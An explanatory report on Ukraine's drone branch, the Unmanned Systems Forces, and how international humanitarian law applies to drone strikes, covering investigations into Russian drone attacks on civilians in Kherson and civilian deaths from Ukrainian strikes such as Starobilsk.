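# Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces and the law of war

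## What are the Unmanned Systems Forces, and what law governs their strikes?

The Unmanned Systems Forces (USF) are the drone branch of Ukraine's armed forces, the first such branch in any country. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy ordered its creation by decree on 6 February 2024, nearly two years into Russia's full-scale invasion. The branch was formally established on 11 June 2024 under Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, reportedly with around 3,000 soldiers.

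International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, limits how armies fight. It binds a drone crew exactly as it binds a gunner or a bomber pilot. Its main texts are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols. Most of the rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, to which both Russia and Ukraine are parties. Drones differ from older weapons mainly in that a crew watching a target on a screen can learn far more about it than a gunner firing at a grid reference, and so has more to check.

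### The branch and its share of Ukrainian strikes

Robert Brovdi, call sign "Magyar", has commanded the USF since 3 June 2025. He was a grain trader who volunteered at the start of the invasion. According to Meduza's *Ukraine's drone forces commander says no part of Russia is safe*, he realised what drones could do after coming under Russian fire near Kherson, and set up a reconnaissance unit in May 2022. The unit grew into a battalion of the marine corps and is now a brigade of the USF. Other existing units also became part of the USF. The 59th Brigade, formerly motorised infantry, joined in January 2025, and the branch later merged with the "Drone Line", a grouping of some of Ukraine's most effective drone units.

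Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military* puts the branch's share of all targets hit by Ukrainian forces at 21% in May 2025 and 36% in July. Kyrylo Veres, who commands one of the branch's brigades, credits the merger and the new commander for the improvement in an interview with the news agency Ukrinform, *Сили безпілотних систем за жовтень можуть дати 40% усіх ліквідацій противника*. Some of the increase presumably comes from the transfers themselves, since a transferred unit's hits are counted under its new branch.

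In June 2026 Brovdi told Reuters, in an interview that RBC-Ukraine relayed, that the USF made up 2.5% of the armed forces and had caused about a third of Russian losses over the previous year. Newer figures allow a rough check:

- In November 2026 the branch counted 20,002 Russian soldiers hit, by Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). The General Staff's figure for all Russian killed and wounded that month was 68,104, by Militarnyi's *Russian Army Lost a Record 68,000 Troops in November* (2026). That makes 29%.
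- In October the two figures were 16,796 and 49,040, or 34%, by h.ua's *Жовтень став рекордним для Сил безпілотних систем України* (2026). Veres had guessed that the branch would account for 40% of the month's kills.
- For targets of every kind the share is lower. The branch counted 64,807 in October, as h.ua reports. The defence ministry counted more than 257,000 verified hits by all Ukrainian drone units, by Укрінформ's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026). That is about a quarter, if both offices count in the same way.

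All these numbers come from Ukrainian sources, including the branch's own reports of its performance, but they make it fairly clear that the USF does not carry out most Ukrainian drone strikes. The navy, marines, air force and National Guard run drone units, as do most brigades of the ground forces. The Security Service (SBU) and military intelligence also send drones deep into Russia. Meduza reports that in April 2026 the SBU said it had organised strikes on oil installations in Perm, while Brovdi claimed a "reconnaissance in force" in Chelyabinsk for his own units. Near the front, almost any strike may now come from a drone. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, puts the proportion at 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

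A villager who sees a quadcopter drop a grenade cannot tell which of these bodies sent it. To trace the strike to the USF, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the unit's own footage, a public claim, or proof of which crews were working that stretch of front. The investigator also needs the date of the strike, because a brigade now in the USF may have belonged to another branch at the time.

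### What the crew sees

A short-range drone is a small drone that a crew flies near the front, usually by live video. It either drops a munition or explodes on its target. A long-range drone is a one-way attack drone that flies tens to thousands of kilometres, often to coordinates the crew sets before launch. Brovdi says that 95% of drone attacks take place on the battlefield and 5% go into Russia (Центр журналистских расследований, *95% дронов используют на поле боя, остальные для ударов по РФ*, 2026).

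In a typical short-range attack, a reconnaissance drone circles above and finds the target, and a second crew flies the armed drone towards it. Both crews may be watching the target, and the pilot can turn the drone away until the last moments. But a radio video signal often breaks up as the drone sinks behind trees or houses, a thermal camera shows warm shapes and little of what people are wearing, and the battery lasts only minutes. Around January 2025, the USF began to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming does not affect these drones, and their video usually stays clear until impact.

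When a long-range drone flies to set coordinates, planners have to check the target before launch, using satellite images and intelligence. The drone may then fly for hours. A fixed target such as a refinery will still be there, but nobody sees who is nearby when the drone arrives. Jamming can also push the drone off course, and air defence can bring it down on a block of flats.

Distance alone no longer separates the two cases. *Meet the Elite Ukrainian Drone Units, 'Ace' Pilots Targeting Russian Fuel Trucks* (Korshak, 2026) describes a "middle strike" campaign that destroyed hundreds of fuel trucks across southern Ukraine from mid-April 2026. Brovdi told the Associated Press that wherever the satellite internet service Starlink reaches in Crimea, his forces can destroy even a heavily defended target with three drones on average. *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*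 (Arhirova, 2026) reports that he also spoke of choosing different munitions for a bridge pier, a fuel truck or a moving train. Nobody can enter a moving train's coordinates the night before, so a person or software has to find it during the flight.

Live video also leaves a record. Staff at Brovdi's command post use pilots' feeds to verify and count Russian losses. The defence ministry keeps videos of hits in DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield information system, where Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, verifies them. Service members logged 1.8 million mission results in one DELTA module in September 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). The ministry says it verifies hits on Russian drones to learn what works. This is different from checking whether a target was lawful. If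 a crew mistook a civilian car for an army one, the car would presumably be counted as a vehicle.

Strikes guided by live video are, in principle, easier for an outside investigator to judge, but the army that carried out the strike holds the best evidence, and its units choose which clips to publish. After a long-range strike without live video, there may be no footage of the approach, and the investigator works from debris, the crater, the likely flight path and any claims the attacker has made.

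### The rules, applied to one car

In an invented case, an unmarked grey car is driving along a road six kilometres behind the Russian front line, in a district where some villagers have stayed. Two men are sitting in front. A USF crew has the car on video and an armed drone in the air with eight minutes of battery left. The case is plausible. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record* (2026), the branch reported hitting 128 vehicles on 3 December 2026 alone, in a single category for "automotive, specialized, and engineering vehicles".

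The crew's first duty is distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52), which means it may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The missing markings don't show whether the men are soldiers or civilians, since soldiers in this war often drive civilian cars. If the men are soldiers, the crew may attack them whether or not they are fighting at that moment, unless they are medics, or are wounded or surrendering. If they are farmers, it may not attack them, even if they are close to the front or using a dangerous road.

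A civilian driver loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities (Article 51(3)). Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance on that phrase, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. The ammunition is a military objective in both cases, but in the second, the driver's likely death counts as civilian harm.

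Two of Brovdi's targets show where the definition of a military objective becomes difficult. He told Arhirova that Crimea's power grid feeds Russian air defences. If so, parts of it can count as military objectives because of how they are used, though civilians also lose electricity, for which he says he has apologised twice. He also named Wildberries, Russia's largest online marketplace, saying that it supplies the Russian military, which the Kremlin denies, and that losing it would make ordinary Russians feel the war. Only the first reason can help to make a warehouse a military objective, because lower civilian morale is not a definite military advantage on the usual reading of Article 52.

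If the crew cannot tell who the two men are, the men count as civilians (Article 50(1)). Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, homes and schools. The list is open but does not mention private cars. In any case, the presumption about the men is enough reason for the crew to hold fire. The treaty does not define how much doubt is needed, and this matters a great deal in practice. Meduza reports that Brovdi told the BBC that enemy personnel should make up about 30% of what the USF hit. Such a quota is lawful because soldiers are lawful targets, but it gives crews a reason to identify a man as a soldier when the picture does not show that he is one.

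Suppose instead that the crew watches two riflemen get into the car and then stop to pick up a woman and a child. The riflemen are still lawful targets, but proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given advantage can justify. A strike here would almost certainly kill two civilians in order to kill two riflemen, which is very hard to defend. The answer would be less obvious if a senior commander were in the passenger seat.

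Proportionality depends on the harm the attacker could reasonably foresee, not on the final toll. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, a commander in the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected from the information available. If a child was asleep under a blanket on the back seat of a targeted vehicle, and no feasible check would have revealed the child, the child's death does not make the strike disproportionate. But if the crew saw the child and attacked anyway, their decision does not become lawful because the warhead failed to explode. The toll can still be evidence of what the crew should have expected.

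Article 57 covers the attacker's precautions. The crew must do everything feasible to verify the target, which usually means everything practically possible in the circumstances. With eight minutes of battery, it can follow the car a little longer, ask the reconnaissance crew for a view through the side windows, or ask the command post whether the same car has been calling at a Russian position. If the men prove to be soldiers, the crew must choose a weapon and a moment that reduce civilian harm, perhaps by waiting until the car has left the village. If a child comes into view on the final approach, it must call off the attack. It must also give advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it; here a warning would lose the target. A crew that sent a drone to set coordinates hours ago may be unable to call it off, so it must do more of this work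 before launch. Guidelines for Ukrainian drone crews from 2025 put such duties into practical terms.

Article 58 requires the Russian force holding the road, as a defender, to keep military objectives away from civilians and move civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. Soldiers who park among village houses and share the villagers' roads in ordinary cars put every other ordinary car at risk. The article also applies to the USF when they are under attack, because a crew that flies drones from the cellar of a house in an inhabited village makes that house a military objective. If one side fails to meet its obligations, the other must still meet its own (Article 51(8)).

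### When a violation is a crime

A state can break these rules without any individual committing a war crime. If the crew carelessly skips a check it could have made and kills two farmers, Ukraine may have violated Article 57, but a careless mistake does not make the pilot a war criminal. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent or knowledge. It covers intentionally directing an attack against civilians and launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. A pilot who recognises the two men as farmers and strikes them anyway fits the first description. The law is less clear about a pilot who does not care who they are. The Yugoslavia tribunal treated recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute's wording is narrower.

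Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court on 1 January 2025, but declared that for seven years it does not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes allegedly committed by its nationals. Lawyers dispute how much legal effect the declaration has, because Ukraine had already accepted the court's jurisdiction for earlier years and without an end date.

A crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, in line with the policy of a state or organisation. Killing a single farmer in a grey car can amount to murder as a crime against humanity if the strike is part of such a campaign and the pilot knows of the campaign. A single video cannot prove this, so investigators have to show a pattern, with many victims over months and crews who could see whom they were attacking. They looked for such a pattern in the Russian drone attacks on Kherson.

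## What have investigators found about Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson?

Russian troops captured Kherson, a city on the right bank of the Dnipro river, in March 2022. Ukrainian forces retook it that November, and the Russians withdrew to the left bank, a few kilometres to the south. The front line hardly moved in the next three years. Russian crews had occasionally hit civilians with drones before, but in the summer of 2024 they began to attack people in the riverside districts every day, mostly with commercially available quadcopters.

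The river keeps the armies apart, so there are fewer troops and heavy weapons near the bank than on most of the front, and drone crews have time to study the same streets. According to *killzone* (2025), a report by Poberezhnyi, Harary and colleagues for the Ukrainian war-crimes documentation group Truth Hounds, 20% to 50% of the pre-war population has stayed in many settlements. But Kherson also contains military objectives. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) reports that Ukrainian troops are positioned throughout the city and fire on Russian forces from there, including from Antonivka and Dniprovskyi, the two riverside areas where its researchers worked. Investigators therefore can't assume that every Russian drone over Kherson was looking for civilians.

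### The investigations

Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 apparently deliberate drone strikes on civilians and civilian objects in those two areas between June and December 2024. The UN's Commission of Inquiry, which the Human Rights Council set up in 2022, looked at a longer stretch of the river. It published *They are hunting us* in May 2025 and a second report that October (Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, 2025).

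| Report | Area | Interviews | Videos and other records | Conclusion about Russian forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission of Inquiry, May 2025 | Kherson and 16 other localities, over more than 100 km | 91 | Over 300 videos, 124 of them geolocated; over 600 Telegram posts | War crimes; murder as a crime against humanity; possible forcible transfer |
| Human Rights Watch, June 2025 | Two areas of Kherson | 59, including 36 survivors and witnesses | 83 videos from Russian Telegram channels | War crimes; "apparent" crimes against humanity |
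| Commission of Inquiry, October 2025 | Over 300 km in Kherson, Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv provinces | 226 | Over 500 videos, 247 of them geolocated | Murder and forcible transfer as crimes against humanity |
| Poberezhnyi and colleagues, 2025 | About 400 km along the Dnipro and its estuary | 39 survivors and witnesses, 3 experts | Daily monitoring of open sources since August 2024 | Potential war crimes and crimes against humanity |

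The Commission's October totals also include its work on the deportation of civilians from Zaporizhzhia province, so not all 226 people spoke about drones.

The Commission's cases also overlap with those of Human Rights Watch. In its May paper, the Commission describes an unnamed 23-year-old woman wounded by a drone while cycling from Antonivka towards Kherson in September 2024. She is almost certainly Anastasia Pavlenko, whom Human Rights Watch interviewed. Adding up the cases would therefore count some people twice, but the fact that both teams heard the same story and found the same video supports her account.

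The Commission relies on Ukrainian officials for its casualty figures. Prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of Kherson province between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. By October 2025, local authorities in the three provinces had reported over 200 killed and over 2,000 injured since July 2024.

Nobody has established what share of Russian drone attacks hit civilians. The Commission quotes Kherson's governor, who counted about 3,300 drone attacks on the region in the thirty days to 13 August 2024, with seven people killed and 112 injured. Some of the other drones must have been aimed at soldiers, and some will have missed or crashed. Russian units also choose which clips to post. The investigators can show that crews attacked civilians often and over a long period, but not that most of their attacks were on civilians.

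### From a strike to intent

Pavlenko was cycling along the main road on 28 September 2024 when a drone took off from a roof and followed her for nearly 300 metres. It dropped a munition that wounded her in the neck, leg and rib. The next day a Telegram channel affiliated with the Russian military posted the drone's footage, which shows her swerving with the drone behind her for at least 13 seconds before the munition falls. Human Rights Watch compared landmarks in such clips with satellite images, used shadows to estimate the time of day, and checked that no earlier copy was online.

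So the pilot had a working video feed and time to look. The caption on the video said that Ukrainian soldiers ride bicycles and that nobody would be allowed to evacuate her. The pilot may have taken her for a soldier, but riding a bicycle is not evidence that she was one, and the law treats anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. The threat to her rescuers would be unlawful even if she had been a soldier.

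A crew might also say that it had lost control of the drone. Poberezhnyi and colleagues worked with two serving Ukrainian drone operators to list signs of whether a drone was under control. A drone under control usually hovers, often descends, and tilts its camera downwards before it drops a munition on a stationary target. A controlled drone that explodes on impact speeds up and makes small corrections just before it hits, and people on the ground can hear the engine rise. If the signal fails, the drone is more likely to fly straight on at a steady pitch, or to climb, cut its engines and fall. Footage from the attacking drone with no lost-signal warning on the screen is better evidence than any of these signs, because it shows that the pilot could still see. Poberezhnyi and colleagues offer the list as an aid, not as sufficient proof. It works less well for fixed-wing drones, some of which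 can steer themselves to a target after losing contact.

Evidence that a pilot aimed at someone does not show that the pilot knew the person was a civilian. The Commission found that most of the attacks took place in daylight, and it identified no soldiers or military equipment near the incidents it investigated. This is persuasive evidence of the pilot's knowledge when the target was walking a dog or repairing a roof. It is weaker for a moving car, because the pilot may not be able to see the occupants, and Human Rights Watch advised Ukraine to mark any civilian vehicles that its forces use for military purposes in these areas. Survivors can establish that the people in a car were civilians, but not that the pilot knew this. Some crews, however, waited until a car had stopped and its passengers had opened the doors before dropping the explosive. These pilots had a chance to see who was inside,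 and they seem to have waited for the doors to open so that the blast would be more deadly.

The attacks on ambulances are even harder to explain as mistakes. On the evening of 28 October 2024, an ambulance crew went to Antonivka to help two people whom a drone had wounded. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), which verified the footage, a drone flew to what appears to be the site of the earlier strike, hovered over the ambulance and dropped a munition towards the people beside it. Dr Serhiy Kucherenko died and two of his colleagues were injured. The pilot may not have seen the ambulance's markings in the dark, but an ambulance is what one would expect at the site of a recent strike. A woman told the Commission that in the village of Veletenske a drone hit the ambulance that came for her, and that another drone then set fire to its replacement and the driver burned to death.

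The Telegram channels are clearer evidence, at least of what the crews' supporters wanted. They warned that emergency services responding to attacks would become "a priority target". From the summer of 2024 they also published maps of a "red zone", one covering about 45 square kilometres, and announced that crews would destroy any transport inside it.

### Deliberate or reckless?

Under the Rome Statute, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. The Commission writes that the evidence "leaves no doubt" that the crews meant to attack civilians. Human Rights Watch says more cautiously in its press release that Russian forces appear to strike "deliberately or recklessly". Poberezhnyi and colleagues conclude that the targeting was deliberate in many cases.

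A pilot who follows the red-zone rule doesn't need to check who is in a car before attacking it. A post of 30 July 2024 stated that civilians moved in the zone at their own risk and that any movement was a target. This goes beyond recklessness, because whoever wrote it knew that civilians were there and proposed to attack them with everyone else. Human Rights Watch rejects the idea that such posts were lawful warnings, because an army cannot remove civilians' protection by announcing that it will ignore it. A crew that acts on these posts is at least making indiscriminate attacks, and if it follows a pedestrian down an empty street before striking, it is hard to call the attack anything but deliberate.

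Russian drones also scattered small PFM antipersonnel mines. One almost severed the foot of Serhii Dolhov, a 50-year-old man who was walking near his home west of Kherson. Dolhov estimated that the mine had been dropped two or three days earlier, so the drone's live video is not evidence that its operator meant to injure him. But scattering mines where people live shows disregard for whoever steps on them.

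### From war crimes to crimes against humanity

The Commission found that the attacks on civilians amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. It considered them widespread because of the number of victims and the length of riverbank affected, and systematic because crews used the same methods almost daily for more than ten months.

A policy behind the attacks is harder to prove, and the Commission cites no order to attack civilians. It infers a policy from the organisation that such a campaign needs, the supply of drones and crews, the publication of the footage, and the lack of any known attempt to stop the attacks. The most active Telegram channel publishing the footage had over 50,000 followers and was registered with the Russian communications regulator. The other evidence is needed because the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes do not allow judges to infer a policy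 from inaction alone.

In its October report, the Commission traced the chain of command. It identified individual operators and drone units, all part of the "Dnepr" Group of Forces under Colonel General Mikhail Teplinsky. In July 2025 Teplinsky told Russia's defence minister about a control system that let the group use drones "according to a unified plan" and track them. He did not say that the plan included attacks on civilians, but a commander with such a system would find it hard to argue that crews along 300 kilometres of river were acting without his knowledge.

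Crews, or people close to them, made this tracing possible by posting their own footage and naming their units. The Commission found that publishing videos of dying and injured civilians was itself the war crime of outrages upon personal dignity. It also concluded that the primary purpose of the attacks was to spread terror, which Additional Protocol I forbids. The description of one channel read, in translation, "We instil fear in the Kherson direction".

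Creating conditions so coercive that people have no real choice but to leave can amount to forcible transfer. In May 2025 the Commission said that Russian forces "may" have committed this crime. By October it had concluded that they had, after finding the same tactics in two more provinces and many attacks on homes. Typically one drone broke a hole in the roof and a second dropped an explosive through it to start a fire, while others hovered above to keep people from putting it out. In the village of Dobra Nadiia, neighbours gave up trying to save a burning house in July 2025 when another drone arrived. Drone crews also attacked generators, electrical substations and the workers who came to repair them.

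Antonivka's population fell from 4,570 in May 2024 to 2,300 that December, according to city authorities' figures in the Human Rights Watch report. Pavlenko, who moved to another city, said she would still live in Kherson if it weren't for the drones. Artillery also drove people out, and the Commission acknowledges that it caused some of the destruction. But the channels' posts telling residents to leave suggest that the drone attacks were meant to drive them out. One post in September 2024 urged them to go "before the leaves fall", when they would lose the cover of the trees. The channels are not official bodies, however, and the finding of forcible transfer depends more than the finding of murder on inferences about what commanders wanted.

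### Russia's response

Russia denies intentionally targeting civilians, according to Particle News' *UN inquiry finds Russia’s drone campaign in southern Ukraine is a crime*. The news aggregator attributes this denial to the Commission's October report, but the report's section on drones does not contain it. Russia does not recognise the Commission and has not answered 35 of its written requests. It also did not reply to an April 2025 letter from Human Rights Watch. Russian officials have made counter-accusations about Ukrainian drones, but the Commission could not verify them without access.

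Russia's denial is weak as a general answer to the Kherson cases. Survivors' accounts match videos that Russian channels published, and Russia has given the investigators no military target for any of the strikes. Russia might have a better argument about commanders' responsibility, because it holds the orders, flight logs and records that would show what they knew. None of the investigating bodies is a court, and a prosecutor would have to prove each accused person's role beyond reasonable doubt.

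### The picture in 2026

The Commission moved on to other subjects in 2026. Its March report dealt with deported children and enforced disappearances, according to the United Nations in Ukraine's *UN Commission concludes that deportation and forcible transfer of Ukrainian children* (2026). In October it concluded that Russia's waves of missile and long-range drone attacks on the energy system amounted to war crimes and to the crime against humanity of "other inhumane acts", according to the United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026). It based this on accounts from 255 people who had lived through the winter without reliable heating or power, and from officials, doctors and non-governmental organisations.

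More recent casualty figures come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU), which verifies civilian deaths and injuries. Its *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports 2,957 civilians killed and 17,218 injured by all weapons combined from January to October 2026. Total casualties were 63% higher than in the same months of 2025. In October alone, 372 civilians were killed and 1,981 injured.

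Short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 across Ukraine in October 2026, 19% of the month's civilian casualties. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) does not divide this figure between the two armies, and its overall count includes 12 deaths in occupied territory, so Russian crews may not be responsible for every case. In August and September 2025, short-range drones had been the leading cause of civilian casualties near the front. In October 2026, long-range missiles and drones caused 55% of casualties nationwide, and glide bombs caused almost as many casualties as short-range drones and killed more people. On 2 November, bombs hit a school and its shelter in Komyshuvakha, in the south-east, where people had gathered for aid. Ukrainian authorities put the dead at 72, according to HRMMU's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks*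 (2026), and HRMMU has confirmed that dozens of them were civilians.

In Kherson region, HRMMU recorded 6 civilians killed and 105 injured by all weapons in October 2026, fewer than in previous months. It thinks a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson city, may partly explain the decrease. While the ceasefire lasted, HRMMU documented no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, but mines continued to kill or injure people.

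## What is known about civilians killed by Ukrainian drones, and has the branch been found responsible?

UN monitors have verified drone attacks on civilians in Russian-occupied territory, and Ukrainian crews probably carried out many of them. The monitors do not name the USF in their main study of these attacks, however. Russian investigators have made the most serious accusations against the branch by name, accusing its commander, Robert Brovdi, over four incidents.

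### Drone casualties in occupied territory

*Deadly Drones* (HRMMU, 2025) reports that short-range drones killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. Russian attacks on government-held territory caused 89% of these casualties. The other 11%, 61 killed and 282 injured, were in Russian-occupied territory.

The attacks in occupied areas resemble those on the Ukrainian side of the front. Drone strikes on cars and buses killed at least 32 people and injured 93, and the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) saw no sign of military use in the cases it reviewed. On 8 December 2024, a drone dropped a munition on a public bus in Horlivka, in Donetsk region, and injured four people over 60. Another drone hit a second bus there a few hours later. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that at least six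 attacks struck clearly marked ambulances.

HRMMU concluded that drone operators had "at the very least" failed to distinguish civilians from military objectives or to take enough precautions. It added that these failures were "particularly pronounced" in government-held areas, so it evidently meant Ukrainian crews as well as Russian ones. However, Russian crews were the only ones whose attacks it described as a pattern consistent with a policy of attacking anyone in a given area.

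HRMMU doesn't explicitly say who flew the drones in occupied territory. Ukrainian crews probably flew those in Horlivka, but this is less certain elsewhere. Residents of occupied Oleshky say that Russian drones attack civilian vehicles trying to leave or bring in supplies, according to Voxeurop's *Life under Russian occupation* (2026). The OSCE's human rights office (ODIHR) heard that Russian forces had stopped people from leaving the town and used civilians to shield military positions, according to its *Civilian casualties rise sharply in Ukraine* (2026).

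Even if a strike is proven to be Ukrainian, the USF may not have carried it out. A drone killed a 58-year-old paramedic in an ambulance in Horlivka on 12 January 2024, nearly a month before Zelenskyy ordered the branch's creation.

Ukrainian drones have since made roads in the occupied south much more dangerous. In May 2026 Volodymyr Saldo, the Russian-appointed governor of Kherson region, restricted trucks without military cargo on part of the R-280 highway. The Conflict Intelligence Team, which analyses the war from open sources, argues in its *Sitrep for May 15-23, 2026* (2026) that Ukrainian forces can now assume any truck on that route belongs to the military. That assumption goes too far legally because, although the decree makes it more likely that a given truck is military, a baker who ignores it is still a civilian. A drone crew that sees signs that a driver is a civilian must not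 attack.

### The Commission's unfinished inquiry

The Commission of Inquiry, which found that Russian drone attacks along the Dnipro were crimes against humanity, also looked into Russian allegations about Ukrainian drones. In September 2025 it said that it could not conclude this work, so it made no finding on whether the allegations were true. ZMINA's *Russian drone attacks on civilians amount to crimes against humanity* (2025) gives the Commission's reasons: it had no access to the territory, it feared for the safety of witnesses, and Russia had not answered its questions.

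HRMMU also had no Ukrainian drone footage from occupied territory to review, because none had been published. It had geolocated more than 100 videos from Russian drones in Kherson region, and that footage was the best evidence there of what a pilot could see.

HRMMU appears to miss many of the injured, judging by its figures. In occupied parts of Donetsk region, it verified 36 people killed and 247 injured, or about seven injured for each death, close to the ratio in government-held territory. In the rest of the occupied territory, it verified 25 killed and 35 injured. At the Donetsk ratio, 25 deaths would imply about 170 injured. Worse medical care near the river may explain some of the difference, but deaths are also easier to confirm from a distance because families post obituaries.

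Across Ukraine, the monthly civilian toll from short-range drones rose from 52 killed and 222 injured in February 2026, according to OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — February 2026* (2026), to a record 111 killed and 710 injured in July, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). In occupied territory, however, HRMMU verified fewer civilian casualties from all weapons in the first half of the year than in 2025, according to *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The actual number may not have fallen. Frontliner reports that public information from these areas is becoming scarcer and that HRMMU thinks the real toll could be significantly higher.

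The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) verified that weapons of all types, not only drones, killed 12 civilians and injured 18 in occupied territory in October 2026. Russian authorities' statements add up to at least 90 people killed and 306 injured there that month, and 59 killed and 402 injured in Russia, according to HRMMU's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026). HRMMU could not verify most of these claims.

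According to the verified figures, occupied territory had just over 1% of Ukraine's civilian casualties that month. If everyone counted in the Russian statements was a civilian, the share would be about 15%. Occupied territory and Russia together would then account for about 27% of civilian casualties in the two countries. Lack of access could therefore hide most of the harm that Ukrainian weapons do, but even by Russia's own numbers, government-held Ukraine had by far the larger toll. None of these figures shows how many of the strikes were unlawful.

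### Starobilsk

For several hours on the night of 21–22 May 2026, Ukrainian drones attacked Starobilsk, an occupied town in Luhansk region about 65 kilometres from the front, and two neighbouring colleges were wrecked. HRMMU later verified that 21 civilians had died when "one or more weapons" struck an educational complex there, according to UN News' *Ukraine civilian casualty toll in May highest in four years* (2026). It did not say who had fired the weapons or whether the strike was lawful.

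The fullest reconstruction is the Kyiv Independent's *What we know about Starobilsk strike Russia turned into propaganda flashpoint* (2026). A five-storey white building housed a teacher-training college, with classrooms on the lower three floors and a dormitory on the upper two. The two-storey red building next to it housed a vocational college. Satellite images suggest that drones struck at least five buildings in the area, but nobody has reliable information about the other three.

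Meduza's *Friends of the dead dispute Ukraine's claim* (2026) includes an interview by the independent journalists' cooperative Bereg with a student called Alina, who was inside. She said the students sheltered on the first floor for about two hours, then went back to their rooms. About 20 minutes later there was another alert, and staff told them to wait in the fourth-floor corridors. A drone hit a car in the courtyard and everyone ran downstairs. Two more drones hit about ten seconds later. Alina got out with four younger students and hid behind trees while drones struck the vocational college and then the white building. She counted 16 explosions.

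Russian officials described the victims as children aged 14 to 18, but the list of the dead published by the occupation authorities gives ages from 18 to 22. The Kyiv Independent found social media accounts for 19 of the 21 people listed, with matching names and ages, condolence messages and no activity after 21 May. The Conflict Intelligence Team counts 16 minors among the wounded. The false claim about ages damages Russia's credibility but does not affect the students' protection under the law of war, because a 20-year-old trainee teacher is also a civilian.

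Ukraine's General Staff said it had struck one of the headquarters of Rubikon, Russia's elite drone unit, in the Starobilsk area. Euromaidan Press' *Starobilsk incident highlights Ukrainian concerns over civilian risk in deep strikes* points out that the General Staff did not say whether the headquarters was inside the colleges, beside them or somewhere else. Alina said there were soldiers in the town but never near her college, and called talk of drone assembly there "nonsense". She had lived in the building and would probably have noticed soldiers coming and going, though she might not have recognised a small command post next door.

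Russia took about 50 foreign correspondents to the site. One of them told Meduza that security forces had kept reporters out of the red building, saying nobody had been hurt there. The building may have been unsafe, or it may have contained something Russia did not want reporters to see.

#### What the law would say

If no soldiers used either college, both buildings were civilian objects, and the strike was a war crime if the planners knew this. If they relied on bad intelligence without doing everything feasible to check it, they violated the law of war but did not necessarily commit a war crime. Students had posted about the college on public pages for years, so planners could easily have learned that people studied there. Jamming might explain one stray drone, but so many hits on the same complex suggest that somebody chose it as a target.

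A Rubikon headquarters in the red building would have been a lawful target, but the white building beside it would not. The planners would have had to weigh the students' likely deaths against the value of the headquarters, and to choose a weapon and a time that reduced the danger. The dormitory was full at night, and the classrooms would have been full by day. Alina's graduation was due on 30 June, so both would presumably have been emptier in July, although Rubikon might have moved by then. Ukraine would also have to explain why several drones hit the white building, because misses count as incidental harm but deliberately aiming at the dormitory would be an attack on civilians.

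If the headquarters was on the lower floors of the white building, then the building, or at least the floors that soldiers occupied, would have been a military objective. Russia would also have broken its duty to keep military objectives away from civilians. The students upstairs would still have been civilians, and more than 80 people reportedly lived there. A room for training drone pilots could hardly justify the risk to them. A command post directing attacks along a large part of the front might have much more military value, but the planners would need strong evidence that it was there and that they could not hit it elsewhere.

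The Conflict Intelligence Team says it has seen no evidence that the military used the dormitory, and the strike would be a war crime even if soldiers had used some of the rooms, because the harm was disproportionate. It also thinks negligence or an intelligence failure is more likely than an intentional attack on civilians. These judgments are hard to reconcile under the Rome Statute, because planners who did not know about the dormitory could not have known that the harm would be clearly excessive, though they may still have broken the law by failing to find out about it.

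The Kyiv Independent found that at least three of the dead students had belonged to a pro-war student organisation, and that one had attended a 2024 summer programme in Alabuga, where Russia makes attack drones. These links don't make them lawful targets. Under the Red Cross guidance on direct participation in hostilities, even civilians who assemble weapons away from the fighting generally keep their protection from attack.

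#### The evidence that is missing

Inspecting the red building could show whether it contained antennas, server racks or military documents, although Russia has had months to remove them. Satellite images from before the strike might show army vehicles, and obituaries might show that Rubikon officers died in Starobilsk that night. Ukraine holds its target file, which should contain the coordinates, the date and source of the intelligence, and any estimate of civilian harm. If the file names the red building, that would be strong evidence of what the planners intended to hit, though they could still have been wrong.

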